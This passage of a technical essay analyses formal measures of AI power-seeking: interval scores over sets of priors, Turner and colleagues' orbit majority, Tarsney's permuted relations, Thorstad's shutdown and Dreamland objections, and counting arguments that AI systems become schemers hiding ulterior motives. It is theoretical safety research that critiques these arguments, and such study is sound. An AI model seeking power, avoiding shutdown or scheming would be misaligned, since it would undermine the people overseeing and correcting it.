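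This makes the ends of the interval easier to find. An extreme point of a set is a prior that isn't a mixture of other priors in the set. If the set has finitely many extreme points and every other prior in it is a mixture of them, the lowest and highest scores both occur at extreme points. *Robust Model Checking with Imprecise Markov Reward Models* (2021) uses the same fact for expectations in general.

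For example, if an evaluator can't decide between independent uniform draws and their fourth powers, strike-out's interval runs from 0.286 to 0.625 and boost's from 0.291 to 0.600. Adding every mixture of the two priors to the set changes neither interval.

Mixing priors differs from mixing goals. Suppose an agent is equally likely to have a goal that assigns 1 to outcome 1 and 0 to outcome 2, or a goal that does the reverse. The agent knows which goal it has when it acts, so boost is worth 0.6 to it in both cases. Under a single goal that assigns 1/2 to each outcome, boost is worth only 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.4. The lowest optimal value over a set of goals can therefore occur at an interior point, whereas some extreme point of a set of priors always attains the lowest average.

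With a finite list of goals, the evaluator can compute the interval in two stages. The evaluator first works out each situation's optimal value under each goal, and needs to do this only once because the best way to pursue a goal doesn't depend on how common the goal is. The evaluator then finds the priors that give the lowest and highest averages of these values. If the limits on the prior are linear, such as "between 10 and 30 per cent of agents have a goal of this kind", this second stage is a linear programme, a standard problem that computers solve quickly.

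The computation is even easier when only a lower and upper bound on each reward are known. *Approximating Euclidean by Imprecise Markov Decision Processes* (2020) computes the ends of an interval of expected costs by setting every cost to its lowest or highest possible value. The same method works for rewards, but it produces a poor measure of power. If every reward can be anything from 0 to 1, every situation gets the interval from 0 to 1, because the set includes goals that rate everything at 0 and others that rate everything at 1. Rescaling each goal to run from 0 to 1 removes these goals.

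### Overlapping intervals can hide agreement

After rescaling, the values of strike-out and boost are both linear in m, so their average scores under a prior depend only on that prior's mean of m.

| Mean of m | Strike-out | Boost | Strike-out minus boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.64 | −0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

Suppose the set contains every prior whose mean lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Strike-out then scores 0.70 to 0.80, and boost scores 0.68 to 0.72. Strike-out is ahead under every prior in the set, by between 0.02 and 0.08, so the pair can be ranked even though the intervals overlap.

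The intervals overlap because their relevant ends come from different priors. Strike-out scores 0.70 when the prior's mean is 0.4, and boost scores 0.72 when it is 0.6. No single prior produces both scores, so comparing them is like comparing one person's height as a child with another's as an adult.

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, distinguishes the two comparisons for choices between gambles. Under interval dominance, A beats B if A's lowest expectation is above B's highest. Under the other rule, which underlies a criterion called maximality, A beats B if the lowest value of A's expectation minus B's, across the probabilities in the set, is positive. If A's whole interval lies above B's, A has the higher expectation under every probability, but this can also happen when the intervals overlap.

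Troffaes's example is a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. One gamble pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, and another pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails. The first gamble's expectation ranges from 1.12 to 2.80, and the second's from about 0.93 to 2.78. The intervals almost coincide, but the first gamble's expectation is higher by at least 0.02 at every probability in the range.

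A ranking of power should therefore compare situations under each prior separately. An evaluator can still compute the intervals first, accept the rankings where they don't overlap, and work out differences only for the remaining pairs. This can save work because, as Troffaes points out, the intervals for n options require only 2n lower and upper expectations, while comparing every pair by its differences takes n² − n calculations. For 100 situations, that is 200 calculations instead of 9,900.

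If the mean can be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, the difference runs from −0.04 to 0.08 and neither method ranks the pair. Ranking by only one end of the interval would give an order, but the order depends on the end chosen, because boost has the higher minimum (0.64 against 0.60) and strike-out has the higher maximum (0.80 against 0.72). The choice therefore matters to anyone who builds a penalty on one end.

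Reporting intervals without the set behind them loses information for the same reason. In the football example, a bet that pays 1 for a win and −1 for a draw has a lower expectation of 0, since a win is at least as likely as a draw. But someone who knows only the lower and upper probabilities of the three results has to allow for a win with probability 1/3 and a draw with probability 1/2, which gives a lower expectation of −1/6. Walley uses this case to argue that bounds on probabilities are often an inadequate summary.

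Even a complete list of pairwise comparisons can fail to show which situations could give the most power, so an evaluator who wants to know this has to consider all the situations together. Suppose an agent wants either to make music or to bake bread, and the set contains every prior over these two goals. Compare the piano room and the oven room with a shed where the agent can attain either goal with probability 0.4. No two of these places can be ranked, because some priors favour one and some favour the other. But the shed never scores highest, since one of the rooms always scores at least 0.5. If the probability in the shed rises to 0.6, the three pairs remain unranked, but the shed now scores highest whenever the probability of wanting music is between 0.4 and 0.6. Levi makes this point about choices among gambles, and concludes that an option should be admissible only if it is best under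 at least one probability in the set.

### How much of the prior could be wrong

An evaluator who has a favourite prior but doesn't fully trust it can build a set of priors around it. One method, which statisticians call contamination, includes every prior made by keeping a share 1 − ε of the original and replacing the remaining ε with any other prior.

If m has a mean of 0.5 under the original prior, replacing 20 per cent of that prior can lower the mean to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, when all the new goals have m = 0, or raise it to 0.6, when they all have m = 1. So 20 per cent contamination produces exactly the range from 0.4 to 0.6 in the example above.

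We can also ask how large ε can be before the ranking fails. Strike-out leads by 0.05 under the original prior and trails by 0.10 when every goal has m = 0. Its lead in the worst case is therefore

(1 − ε) × 0.05 − ε × 0.10 = 0.05 − 0.15ε

This reaches zero at ε = 1/3. Strike-out keeps its lead until the least favourable goals have replaced a third of the prior. The ranking would look much more fragile if we compared separate intervals, because the two intervals already touch at ε = 1/7.

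In general, the share that can be replaced is the average lead divided by the sum of that lead and the worst loss under any single goal. The results below vary the number of slips that boost allows, again starting from a mean of 0.5.

| Slips added | Ahead at the start | Share of the prior that can be replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | strike-out | all of it |
| 2 | strike-out | 33% |
| 3 | neither | none |
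| 10 | boost | 64% |
| 1,000 | boost | 99.6% |

This contamination figure, the share of the prior that can be replaced, measures how far the prior itself could be mistaken. The violation ratio depends instead on how much the goals in the prior already disagree. If every goal in the original prior has m = 1/2, all of them favour strike-out over boost with two slips, so the violation ratio is 0. If half have m = 0 and half have m = 1, the violation ratio is 1/3. The share that can be replaced is 1/3 in both cases.

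The result also depends on which goals can be added when the prior changes. In the Pac-Man example with the crash, going right is ahead by about 0.25 on average if the 12 versions of the goal have equal weight. If the replacements are limited to the same 12 versions, going right loses by only 0.01 under the worst of them, so about 96 per cent of the prior can change before going right loses its average lead. If any goal on a scale from 0 to 1 is allowed, the worst one assigns 1 to death and 0 to everything else. Going right then loses by the full 1, and only about 20 per cent of the prior can change.

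### Narrowing the set of goals

Research on decision processes with uncertain rewards offers ways to find out which goals are possible. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) describes a system for users who can't give an exact reward for every state and action but can give bounds. A policy's regret under a reward function is the value it loses compared with the best policy for that function. The system chooses the policy whose largest regret, over all reward functions within the bounds, is smallest. It then asks the user questions, such as whether a particular reward is at least b. Each answer tightens a bound, and the system can stop asking once this largest regret is small enough.

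Finding the largest regret only requires checking the reward functions at the corners of the permitted region, but there are usually too many corners to list. Regan and Boutilier start with a few reward functions and find the best policy against those. They then search for the reward function that is worst for this policy, add it to the list, and repeat until the search finds nothing worse.

Regret itself would be a poor measure of power. An agent with only one available lottery has no regret, because it could not have done better, but it also has no choice. Suppose an agent wants one particular outcome of the three but has to act before learning which. In both strike-out and boost, it can guarantee a 1/3 chance of getting that outcome by randomising. If it knew its goal, its chance would be 1/2 in strike-out and 3/5 in boost, so its regret is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 in strike-out and 3/5 − 1/3 =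 4/15 in boost. Strike-out therefore looks better by regret, even though boost is better for each of the three goals when the agent knows which it has. Regan and Boutilier need a policy that works before anyone knows the exact rewards, whereas an interval score assumes that the agent knows its goal and only the evaluator doesn't.

*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) speeds up the regret calculation by building on a method that lists every policy that is optimal for some reward function. Such a list would also help measure power, because an evaluator could find the optimal value under any goal by checking the policies on it.

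Behaviour can also narrow the set. If an agent that chooses well picks strike-out over boost, its m must be at least 1/3. That wouldn't settle whether strike-out or a boost of ten slips gives it more, which depends on whether m is above 9/11. Methods that infer rewards from behaviour routinely face this problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) computes the set of reward functions that fit several people's demonstrations. A reward function that values everything equally also fits them, so the method adds further constraints before selecting one representative function. An evaluator of power could skip the selection and keep the set.

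### Is the set as arbitrary as a prior?

Limits of 0.4 and 0.6 assume less than a mean of exactly 0.5, because anyone who accepts that mean must also accept that it lies between the limits, but not the reverse. The limits take two numbers instead of one, but Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, answers a similar complaint about probabilities. Someone can say that Aristotle lived between 400 and 300 BC without knowing any exact dates, so two bounds don't take twice as much knowledge as one precise value.

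The limits can also come from judgements that aren't stated as numbers. If an evaluator judges only that agents rate the middle outcome, on average, at least halfway up the scale, then the mean of m is between 0.5 and 1, and strike-out is ahead by 0.05 to 0.20. The opposite judgement, that the mean is at most 0.5, leaves the pair unranked. The principle of maximum entropy gives the uniform prior over m in both cases, and also with no judgement at all. Walley objects to the principle for this reason. In the football example, it gives each result a probability of 1/3 whether or not the person has made the three judgements.

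Choosing a set also affects the ranking less than choosing a single prior does. Replacing one prior with another can reverse a ranking, but adding priors to a set can only remove a ranking. Two evaluators whose sets share even one prior can't rank a pair strictly in opposite directions, because both rankings would have to hold under the shared prior.

These advantages don't remove the arbitrariness, because two sets with no prior in common can still give opposite rankings. If the mean lies between 0.1 and 0.3, boost is ahead under every prior, by 0.01 to 0.07. An evaluator who wants strike-out to win can instead set the lower limit just above 1/3. The best protection is to publish the point at which the ranking changes. Readers who know that strike-out leads whenever the mean exceeds 1/3 can apply their own limits, which they couldn't do if they saw only the two scores under a uniform prior.

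An evaluator can't avoid choosing which priors to include by including all of them. The set of all priors leads back to unanimous dominance, and even the set of all permutation-invariant priors leaves strike-out and boost unranked. The widest sets also prevent learning, a problem the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls belief inertia. If the probability of a hypothesis can be anything from 0 to 1, it can still be anything from 0 to 1 after ordinary evidence, because some prior in the set is so extreme that the evidence barely changes it.

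Suppose an agent has m = 0 or m = 1, and the evaluator's probability for m = 1 lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The evaluator then observes behaviour that is four times as likely if m = 1. By Bayes' rule, the range becomes about 0.31 to 0.97, which is still slightly too wide to rank the pair. A second, independent observation of the same strength moves the range to about 0.64 to 0.99, and strike-out is ahead at every probability in that range. If the evaluator had started with the full range from 0 to 1, no number of such observations would have been enough to rank the pair.

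## Whether counting permutations assumes a prior over goals

An evaluator who keeps a set of priors has to decide which ones to include. Orbit majority counts each relabelled version of a goal once. This seems to avoid the decision, because it doesn't require estimating how likely each version is, but it gives every version the same weight, much as a uniform prior would.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to their definition that their use of "votes" and "most" puts the counting measure on each orbit, which gives every member equal weight. People may be more likely to specify some members than others.

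The forum post *Categorical-measure-theoretic approach to optimal policies tending to seek power* takes the complaint further. Its writer thinks that a claim about "most" priors should come with a broad, uninformative weighting over all priors. The writer objects that orbit majority, which looks at one orbit at a time, describes small pieces of the space of priors rather than the whole, and comes close to assuming the conclusion. Thorstad doubts that facts about relabelled versions of an agent's goal reveal much about what the agent will do, since it pursues the goal it has.

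Mathematics gives a definite answer to whether majorities inside orbits add up to a majority overall, but whether relabelled goals deserve equal weight depends on where goals come from.

### From votes to probabilities

For single goals, the following holds for any two situations A and B:

A wins or ties the vote in every orbit exactly when, under every permutation-invariant prior, a goal is at least as likely to favour A as to favour B

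Suppose A wins or ties every vote, and we draw a goal from a permutation-invariant prior and relabel its outcomes with a permutation chosen at random. Relabelling leaves the prior unchanged, so the new goal has the same distribution as the first. Given the first goal, the new one is equally likely to be any member of its orbit. (For the utilities 10, 0 and 0, the six permutations produce each of three versions twice.) The new goal is therefore at least as likely to favour A as B, because at least as much of the orbit favours A. This remains true after averaging over the first goal, so A is at least as likely as B to be favoured under any such prior, however much probability it gives to each orbit.

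Suppose that more goals in some orbit favour B than A. A prior that gives every member of that orbit the same probability, and all other goals none, is permutation-invariant. Under this prior, a goal is more likely to favour B than A.

Majorities inside orbits therefore add up to an overall majority, however the orbits are weighted against each other. The forum writer had looked for one natural measure over all priors but found none, since the space of priors has infinitely many dimensions and no uniform distribution. The writer tried drawing a reward function uniformly at random and putting all the probability on it. The writer also tried a Dirichlet process, a standard way of generating random distributions around a central one, with the uniform prior at its centre. The writer rejected both because they make the uniform prior too central and leave many priors out.

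No single measure is needed, because the argument above works for priors as well as for goals. If a prior is drawn from a measure that relabelling leaves unchanged, relabelling the prior at random doesn't change its distribution. A state that wins or ties every vote on POWER is therefore at least as likely to have more POWER than its rival as to have less. This holds for every such measure, including both of the writer's.

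### Random agents and a gap in a proof

The same equivalence links orbit majority to the random agents that Tarsney studies. He calls a relation weakly instrumentally convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked situation as the lower. His conditions on priors besides permutation invariance don't affect the equivalence. If more goals in some orbit favour B than A, a prior that meets those conditions can put nearly all its probability on that orbit, spread the rest symmetrically over other goals, and still make B the likelier choice. Orbit majority for single goals is therefore the broadest relation with Tarsney's property.

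Tarsney uses a narrower relation, permuted inclusion, which ranks one menu at least as high as another if some relabelling of the outcomes places the second menu inside the first. His Proposition 3 states that this relation is weakly convergent for any permutation, but symmetry guarantees this only for involutions. The two one-lottery menus used earlier to show why the pairing argument needs involutions are a counterexample. Their lotteries give the three outcomes probabilities 2/3, 1/3, 0 and 0, 2/3, 1/3. Each menu is a relabelling of the other, so permuted inclusion ranks them equal. But an agent that wants exactly one of the three outcomes, with each equally likely to be the one it wants, chooses the second menu with probability 2/3.

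The proof assumes that a menu and its relabelled copy are equally likely to beat each other. This follows from symmetry if the relabelling is an involution, meaning that applying it again turns the copy back into the original. Tarsney's Proposition 4, where the copy must lie in the interior of the larger menu, relies on the same step. It fails for a similar pair in which both lotteries are moved slightly off the edge of the triangle and the first menu is widened a little in every direction. Turner and colleagues avoid the problem because their definition of a copy requires an involution.

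### No single prior

Orbit majority does not assume uniform draws. If it did, it would rank strike-out above boost, because with three independent uniform utilities, m is also uniform and a goal favours strike-out with probability 2/3. With the fourth powers of such draws, the probability falls to about 0.37. Both priors are permutation-invariant, and orbit majority leaves the pair unranked because they give opposite rankings.

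A permutation-invariant prior is the only member of its orbit, so a state that wins or ties every POWER vote among bounded priors has at least as much POWER under each bounded permutation-invariant prior. The reverse doesn't hold for average optimal value, as the Pac-Man example with a 1 per cent chance of a crash shows. Under any permutation-invariant prior, going left is worth the average value of a single outcome. Going right is worth 0.01 times that average plus 0.99 times the average of the better of two outcomes. The better of two outcomes can't average less than a single one, so going right has at least as high an average optimal value under every such prior. Orbit majority still leaves the pair unranked, because going right loses one vote by 5 to 7.

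So orbit majority assumes a symmetry that many priors share, and doesn't depend on any one of them. It also applies to lopsided priors, but only by comparing them with their relabelled versions. Someone who is sure that Pac-Man wants to die can accept that most relabellings of this belief would favour going right, and still expect him to go left.

### How unequal the versions can be

Many of these rankings hold without perfect symmetry. Of the six versions of Pac-Man's goal with utilities 10, 5 and 0, four favour going right and two favour going left, which leads to death. If the two versions that favour going left have probability 0.3 each and the others 0.1 each, going left is better with probability 0.6. But if no version is more than twice as likely as another, going right is at least as likely to be better as going left. In general, a ranking backed by an n-to-1 majority holds if no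 version of a goal is more than n times as likely as another. In the full game, where perhaps one reward function in a million favours dying at once, the probabilities could differ by a factor of almost a million without reversing the ranking.

Designers may create even larger differences. Turner and colleagues grant that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but say that finding one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking may still be hard. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that this difficulty needs a separate argument. A theorem that assumes almost nothing about designers shows at most that they should use some judgement when choosing a reward function.

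In his later paper, Thorstad gives an agent a goal that assigns a value of 3 to being shut down and values of 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 to the other seven states in Turner and colleagues' example. Rearranging these values among the eight states gives 1,680 versions of the goal. For an agent that maximises its average reward, shutdown is the single best place to end up in 321 of them, or 19 per cent. Thorstad argues that we can infer from this that the agent was lucky to get a goal that favours shutdown only if training could easily have produced the other versions, and the model contains no training.

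Thorstad gives the analogy of a man who can help an old lady across the street or rob her. The man values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping these values produces a goal that favours robbery, but that doesn't mean he could easily have grown up with that goal. Thorstad then adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500. Helping is now best in only 6 of the 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts, but adding crimes to the list hardly makes the man more likely to commit one.

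A calculation supports him. Suppose that the man's upbringing leaves a 1 per cent chance that he favours some crime, that the versions favouring a crime are all equally likely, and that the versions favouring help are also equally likely among themselves. With three crimes on the list, three versions favour a crime for every one that favours helping, but each helping version is 297 times as likely as each criminal one. With 300 crimes, the ratio of criminal to helping versions is 300 to 1, and each helping version is 29,700 times as likely as each criminal one. Both ratios grow by the same factor, so adding crimes never makes a criminal goal more likely.

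This is a serious objection to using orbits to predict behaviour. It is a weaker objection to using them to compare power, because on the dispositional view an agent has the power to do things it would never choose to do. A man who could rob the old lady has that power even if his upbringing means he never would. But an evaluator who gives this reply can no longer justify equal weights by saying that the versions are equally likely. Using equal weights is then a decision to treat all outcomes alike, much like Heitzig and Potham's neutrality axiom.

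### Does ignorance justify symmetry?

Tarsney defends permutation invariance as a way to represent ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no reason to expect it to value one outcome more than another, so every reassignment of the same utilities to outcomes should be equally likely. He applies the same reasoning to attitudes towards power itself. Without further information, an agent is as likely to dislike seeking power for its own sake as to have an equally strong liking for it. He doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

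A well-known weakness of arguments from ignorance is that the answer can depend on what probability is spread evenly over. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if the chord's two endpoints are chosen at random, 1/2 if its midpoint is chosen at random along a radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is chosen at random inside the circle. Nothing in the question determines which of these methods is right.

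All three methods share a symmetry, since they treat every direction alike, but they still disagree. A rule that accepted only conclusions that hold under every prior with that symmetry would leave the question open. Orbit majority is similarly cautious, so the paradox weakens it less than it weakens arguments that start from one uniform prior. But the same problem arises when someone has to decide which things to treat alike.

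In the comments on the post, one reader argued that friendly goals would occupy a tiny share of almost any space of goals, unless somebody built very specific information into the description. The writer called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and replied that very few of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet natural selection can easily favour legs. The writer still accepted counting as some evidence, with less weight the further the count is from how developers train real systems. This seems a reasonable middle position, though it leaves open how much to reduce the weight.

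Belrose and Pope (2024) started a similar dispute with *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They criticise the argument that AI systems will probably become schemers, which hide ulterior motives behind good behaviour, because so many goals would lead to scheming. They point out that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks will memorise their training examples and learn nothing general. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with two numbers of up to four digits. The network learned to add, even though almost every function that gets those 992 problems right fails on the rest.

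Training therefore favoured some functions over others strongly enough to outweigh the count. One can reply that, before anyone knew how training behaves, it was reasonable to think networks might well memorise. On that view, counting is a poor guide only for people who ignore better evidence they have. Turner sided with the critics and described his own two papers on orbits as irrelevant counting arguments.

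### Dreamland

Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. Turner and colleagues' theorem then implies that entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal as entering either of the other regions.

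In the environment with the shutdown, return and open states, an agent that maximises its average reward can settle in shutdown or in three other places. If all four rewards are different, shutdown is best in a quarter of the versions. If 97 dream states replace shutdown, one of them is best in 97 per cent of the versions.

A defender of the theorem can accept this result. Thorstad answers that the danger would then be easy to remove, because designers could provide a Dreamland and most agents would enter it. The result makes some sense as a measure of power, since an agent that can choose among 97 dreams does control something. But if no goal anyone cares about distinguishes between the dreams, this control is worth as little as the irrelevant influence that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues object to in empowerment.

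The other reply is that a sophisticated agent would see that the dreams are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this, but he thinks it gives up the original argument, because the number of states no longer matters. But if every goal gives all the dreams a single value, we can still make the argument by permuting values among four kinds of place instead of 100 states. Dreamland is then best in a quarter of the versions again. However, we could just as well group the other three places together as ways of being awake. With one value for dreaming and another for being awake, Dreamland is best in half of the versions.

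The same environment thus gives 97, 25 or 50 per cent, depending on which places count as different. No prior can avoid this choice by being symmetric at every level. If a prior is symmetric over all 100 states and also assigns probability 1 to the dreams having equal value, then by symmetry it must assign probability 1 to any two states having equal value. The agent would then be indifferent among all 100 states.

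Orbit majority is therefore open to the same objection as Heitzig and Potham's score, that splitting "make music" into separate outcomes changes the result. The piano room and the oven room tie if the only outcomes are music and bread, but the piano room ranks higher if Bach and jazz count as separate outcomes.

### Goals built from features

Turner has since accepted that the goals people might realistically specify are not closed under permutation, meaning that relabelling a realistic goal can produce an unrealistic one. Designers reward things they can observe, such as a touchdown or the dots that Pac-Man eats. Most relabelled versions of such a goal would reward some screen arrangements and penalise others without any simple rule. In an environment with a trillion states, nobody could choose a separate value for each one.

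His remedy is to build goals from features and permute the feature weights instead of the state values. For the agent that can settle in two places on the left or three on the right, the original theorem guarantees only that going right is best for at least half of the versions of a goal. Suppose instead that the goal depends only on the shape the agent is standing on, and that the agent can reach only triangles on the left but can choose a circle or a star on the right. Going right is then best for at least two thirds of the ways to assign the three weights.

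Features can also weaken or remove a majority. A description that records only whether the agent survives tends to produce an equal split, even if permuting the values of states would have produced a majority of 1,000 to 1. In another of Turner's examples, reward is a weighted sum of the agent's two coordinates. Going left ends at (−1, −1) and going right ends at (1, 1). Weights of 2 and 1 favour going right, even when swapped, while weights of −2 and −1 favour going left in either order. Neither direction wins a majority for every choice of weights, so the pair is unranked.

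Sometimes the signs of the reward weights matter more than any count of permutations. Turner considers training an agent on the strategy game *StarCraft II* with a reward that weights the resources it holds at the end. If all the weights are negative, the agent learns to throw its resources away, even if that means losing the game. If any weight is positive, it gathers as much of that resource as it can. The agent's behavior therefore depends on which weights a designer might plausibly choose.

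Turner and Tadepalli's theorem already allows for such restrictions. It counts only the permitted members of each orbit, and each permutation that redirects a choice must lead to another permitted goal. The Pac-Man example, again with utilities of 10, 5 and 0, shows how much this condition matters.

| Permitted goals | Versions favouring fruit | Versions favouring death |
|---|---|---|
| all | 4 | 2 |
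| death is worth least | 2 | 0 |
| the cherry is worth least | 1 | 1 |
| the cherry is worth less than death | 1 | 2 |

Ruling out goals can't reverse a strict ranking under unanimous dominance, because every remaining goal can still be achieved at least as well from the higher-ranked situation, but it can under orbit majority, as the last row shows. The goal that gives death 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0 normally has two partners, one with the cherry on top and one with the apple on top. Both partners give the cherry a higher value than death, so ruling out all goals that do this removes both partners but keeps the goal that gives death 10.

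Each restriction also changes the family of priors behind the result. By the same argument as before, winning or tying every restricted vote is equivalent to being at least as likely to be preferred under every prior that gives the permitted members of each orbit equal probability. For goals built from shapes, such a prior makes every reassignment of the weights to the shapes equally likely. That assumption may be easier to defend than symmetry over a trillion states, but it requires evidence about how designers choose the weights.

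## Whether the majority relation is really an ordering

Evidence about designers can change which versions of a goal are counted, but it can't make the results of separate votes consistent. If X beats Y and Y beats Z, an ordering must also place X above Z. Majority voting doesn't guarantee this, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century, and orbit majority uses a separate vote for each pair of situations.

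### Majorities in a circle

A reader of Turner and Tadepalli's paper pointed out in an online discussion that its majorities can form a cycle. The reader's example was a three-by-three table of numbers. Dividing them by six turns the rows into lotteries:

| Lottery | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 |
| Y | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 |
| Z | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 |

Suppose that each lottery is the only one on its menu, and that the agent wants exactly one of the three outcomes. X is better than Y if the agent wants outcome 1 or 3, Y is better than Z if it wants outcome 1 or 2, and Z is better than X if it wants outcome 2 or 3. Each lottery beats the next under two of the three possible goals, so the majority relation is cyclic.

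This cycle disappears if other goals count too. An agent that values two outcomes equally and the third at zero only cares about avoiding the third. Of the three versions of this goal, two favour Y over X, two favour Z over Y, and two favour X over Z, which reverses every earlier result. Each pair now has one orbit on each side, so orbit majority leaves all three lotteries unranked.

With larger menus, however, a cycle can remain even if every possible goal counts. Suppose an agent names a target outcome and a different fallback outcome. The target happens with the probability in the table below, and otherwise the fallback happens.

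| Menu | Target is outcome 1 | Target is outcome 2 | Target is outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

An agent with a single favourite outcome targets it and names its next choice as the fallback, so it does best with the menu that gives its favourite the highest probability. A is better than B for agents whose favourite is outcome 1 or 3, and they make up two thirds of any orbit of goals with a single favourite. The same proportion does better with B than C, and with C than A. Agents with two equal favourites name one as the target and the other as the fallback, which works perfectly on all three menus, so they don't count for or against any menu. Orbit majority therefore ranks A strictly above B, B strictly above C, and C strictly above A.

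The cycle also affects predictions. A random agent of the kind Tarsney studies is more likely to choose A over B than the reverse, and likewise B over C and C over A, even though no single agent has circular preferences.

### Votes among priors

Turner and colleagues require the majority comparison of POWER to hold in the orbit of every bounded prior, which rules out strict cycles. A permutation-invariant prior is the only member of its orbit, so the majority result there is the comparison under that prior. If state s ranks at least as high as t, t at least as high as v, and v at least as high as s, then all three states must have equal POWER under every permutation-invariant bounded prior.

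States that tie in this way can't rank strictly above one another. Suppose s and t have equal POWER under every permutation-invariant prior, but s wins the vote in the orbit of some prior D. With n states there are n! permutations. Take every relabelling of D except the one that changes nothing, and mix them with equal weights. Averaged over all n! permutations, the lead of s is zero, because that average is a permutation-invariant prior. This gives

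lead under the mixture = −(lead under D) ÷ (n! − 1)

The same calculation works for every relabelling of D, so each vote flips in the mixture's orbit and t wins there. The two states are therefore unranked unless they tie in every orbit.

Menus A and B show the effect of the extra voters. Suppose an evaluator knows that an agent wants one of two particular outcomes, each with probability 1/2. There are three such priors, one for each outcome the agent doesn't want. When the unwanted outcome is 1, 2 or 3, A's average values are 0.75, 0.85 and 0.80 respectively, and B's are 0.80, 0.75 and 0.85. B wins this vote two to one, although A wins the vote among priors that are certain which single outcome the agent wants.

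Strict cycles therefore require a restricted class of priors, such as the class containing only single goals. Turner and Tadepalli's definition lets the user choose which class of goals or other parameters to count, so it allows cycles unless the user checks for them.

Even with every bounded prior included, the relation isn't transitive. Let W be the lottery with probabilities 1/6, 3/6 and 2/6. Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns X into W, and swapping 1 and 3 turns W into Y. By the pairing argument, W ties with both X and Y in every orbit. But X and Y are unranked, because X beats Y when the agent wants one outcome and loses to Y when the agent wants to avoid one.

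Small changes turn these ties into strict rankings. If the agent can move up to 0.01 of probability between outcomes in W, and up to 0.02 in Y, then the enlarged Y ranks strictly above the enlarged W, which ranks strictly above X. But X and the enlarged Y are still unranked, since X's advantages among agents that want one outcome are at least 1/6. Orbit majority is therefore not even a partial order.

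Turner and Tadepalli prove a weaker property that they call limited transitivity. Suppose that B beats C by majority, that A is at least as good as B for every goal, and that C is at least as good as D for every goal. Then A beats D by majority, because A is better than D for every goal where B is better than C, and C is better than B for every goal where D is better than A. So the first option in a chain of comparisons beats the last by majority if only one step is a majority and the others are unanimous.

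### Three states at once

Pairwise majorities can also mislead when they form a consistent order. In Turner and colleagues' example, the shutdown state has less POWER than the return state by orbit majority, and the return state has less than the open state. They warn that most priors may still not rank all three states in that order, because the two majorities may consist of different priors.

The difference can be large. Take a goal that gives the environment's eight states eight evenly spaced rewards, and let γ = 0.1. Five of those states affect the comparison. Shutdown offers its own reward, the return state offers almost the higher of two rewards, and the open state offers the higher of two others. (With so low a discount rate, having to come back on alternate steps costs the return state too little to change any comparison.)

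| Claim about POWER | Share of the goal's versions |
|---|---|
| return state above shutdown | 2/3 |
| open state above shutdown | 2/3 |
| open state above return state | 1/2 |
| open state above return state, and return state above shutdown | 4/15 |

For the full order to hold, the highest of the five rewards must belong to the open state or its neighbour, which happens in 2/5 of the versions. Shutdown's reward must also not be the highest of the other three, which happens in 2/3 of those versions. The full order therefore holds in 4/15 of the versions, or about 27 per cent. The order with the open and return states exchanged is equally common, so it would be wrong to say that either holds for "most goals".

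### What an involution prevents

Going from X to W to Y also explains why Turner and colleagues restrict copies to involutions. Each step is a swap, but two swaps in succession can move every outcome one place along, and that shift isn't an involution.

A swap makes a random goal equally likely to favour either of two relabelled copies, but a shift doesn't. The shift that turns X into Y also turns Y into Z and Z into X, so under any permutation-invariant prior

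chance that X beats Y = chance that Y beats Z = chance that Z beats X

All three chances can be 2/3.

Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability condition can use any permutation without this problem, because it directly requires the permutation to turn every goal favouring one option into a goal favouring the other. Among agents that want a single outcome, only the one that wants outcome 2 favours Y over X, and swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns its goal into one that favours X. The vote can therefore be retargeted from Y to X. It can also be retargeted from Z to Y and from X to Z, so the theorem correctly predicts all three majorities in the cycle.

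### Tarsney's permuted relations

Tarsney wants a measure of power that doesn't depend on which outcomes an agent can bring about, because an observer who doesn't know the agent's goals can't know which outcomes matter to it. His relation of permuted inclusion therefore allows any relabelling of the outcomes. A stricter relation, permuted interiority, also requires the relabelled menu to lie inside the larger one without touching its boundary.

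A menu can be strictly larger by permuted inclusion without attracting more agents. In one example, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones, and the lower menu also has a second lottery. But every agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and every agent with the opposite preference goes down. The second lottery only helps agents that would have gone down anyway, so the two choices are equally likely.

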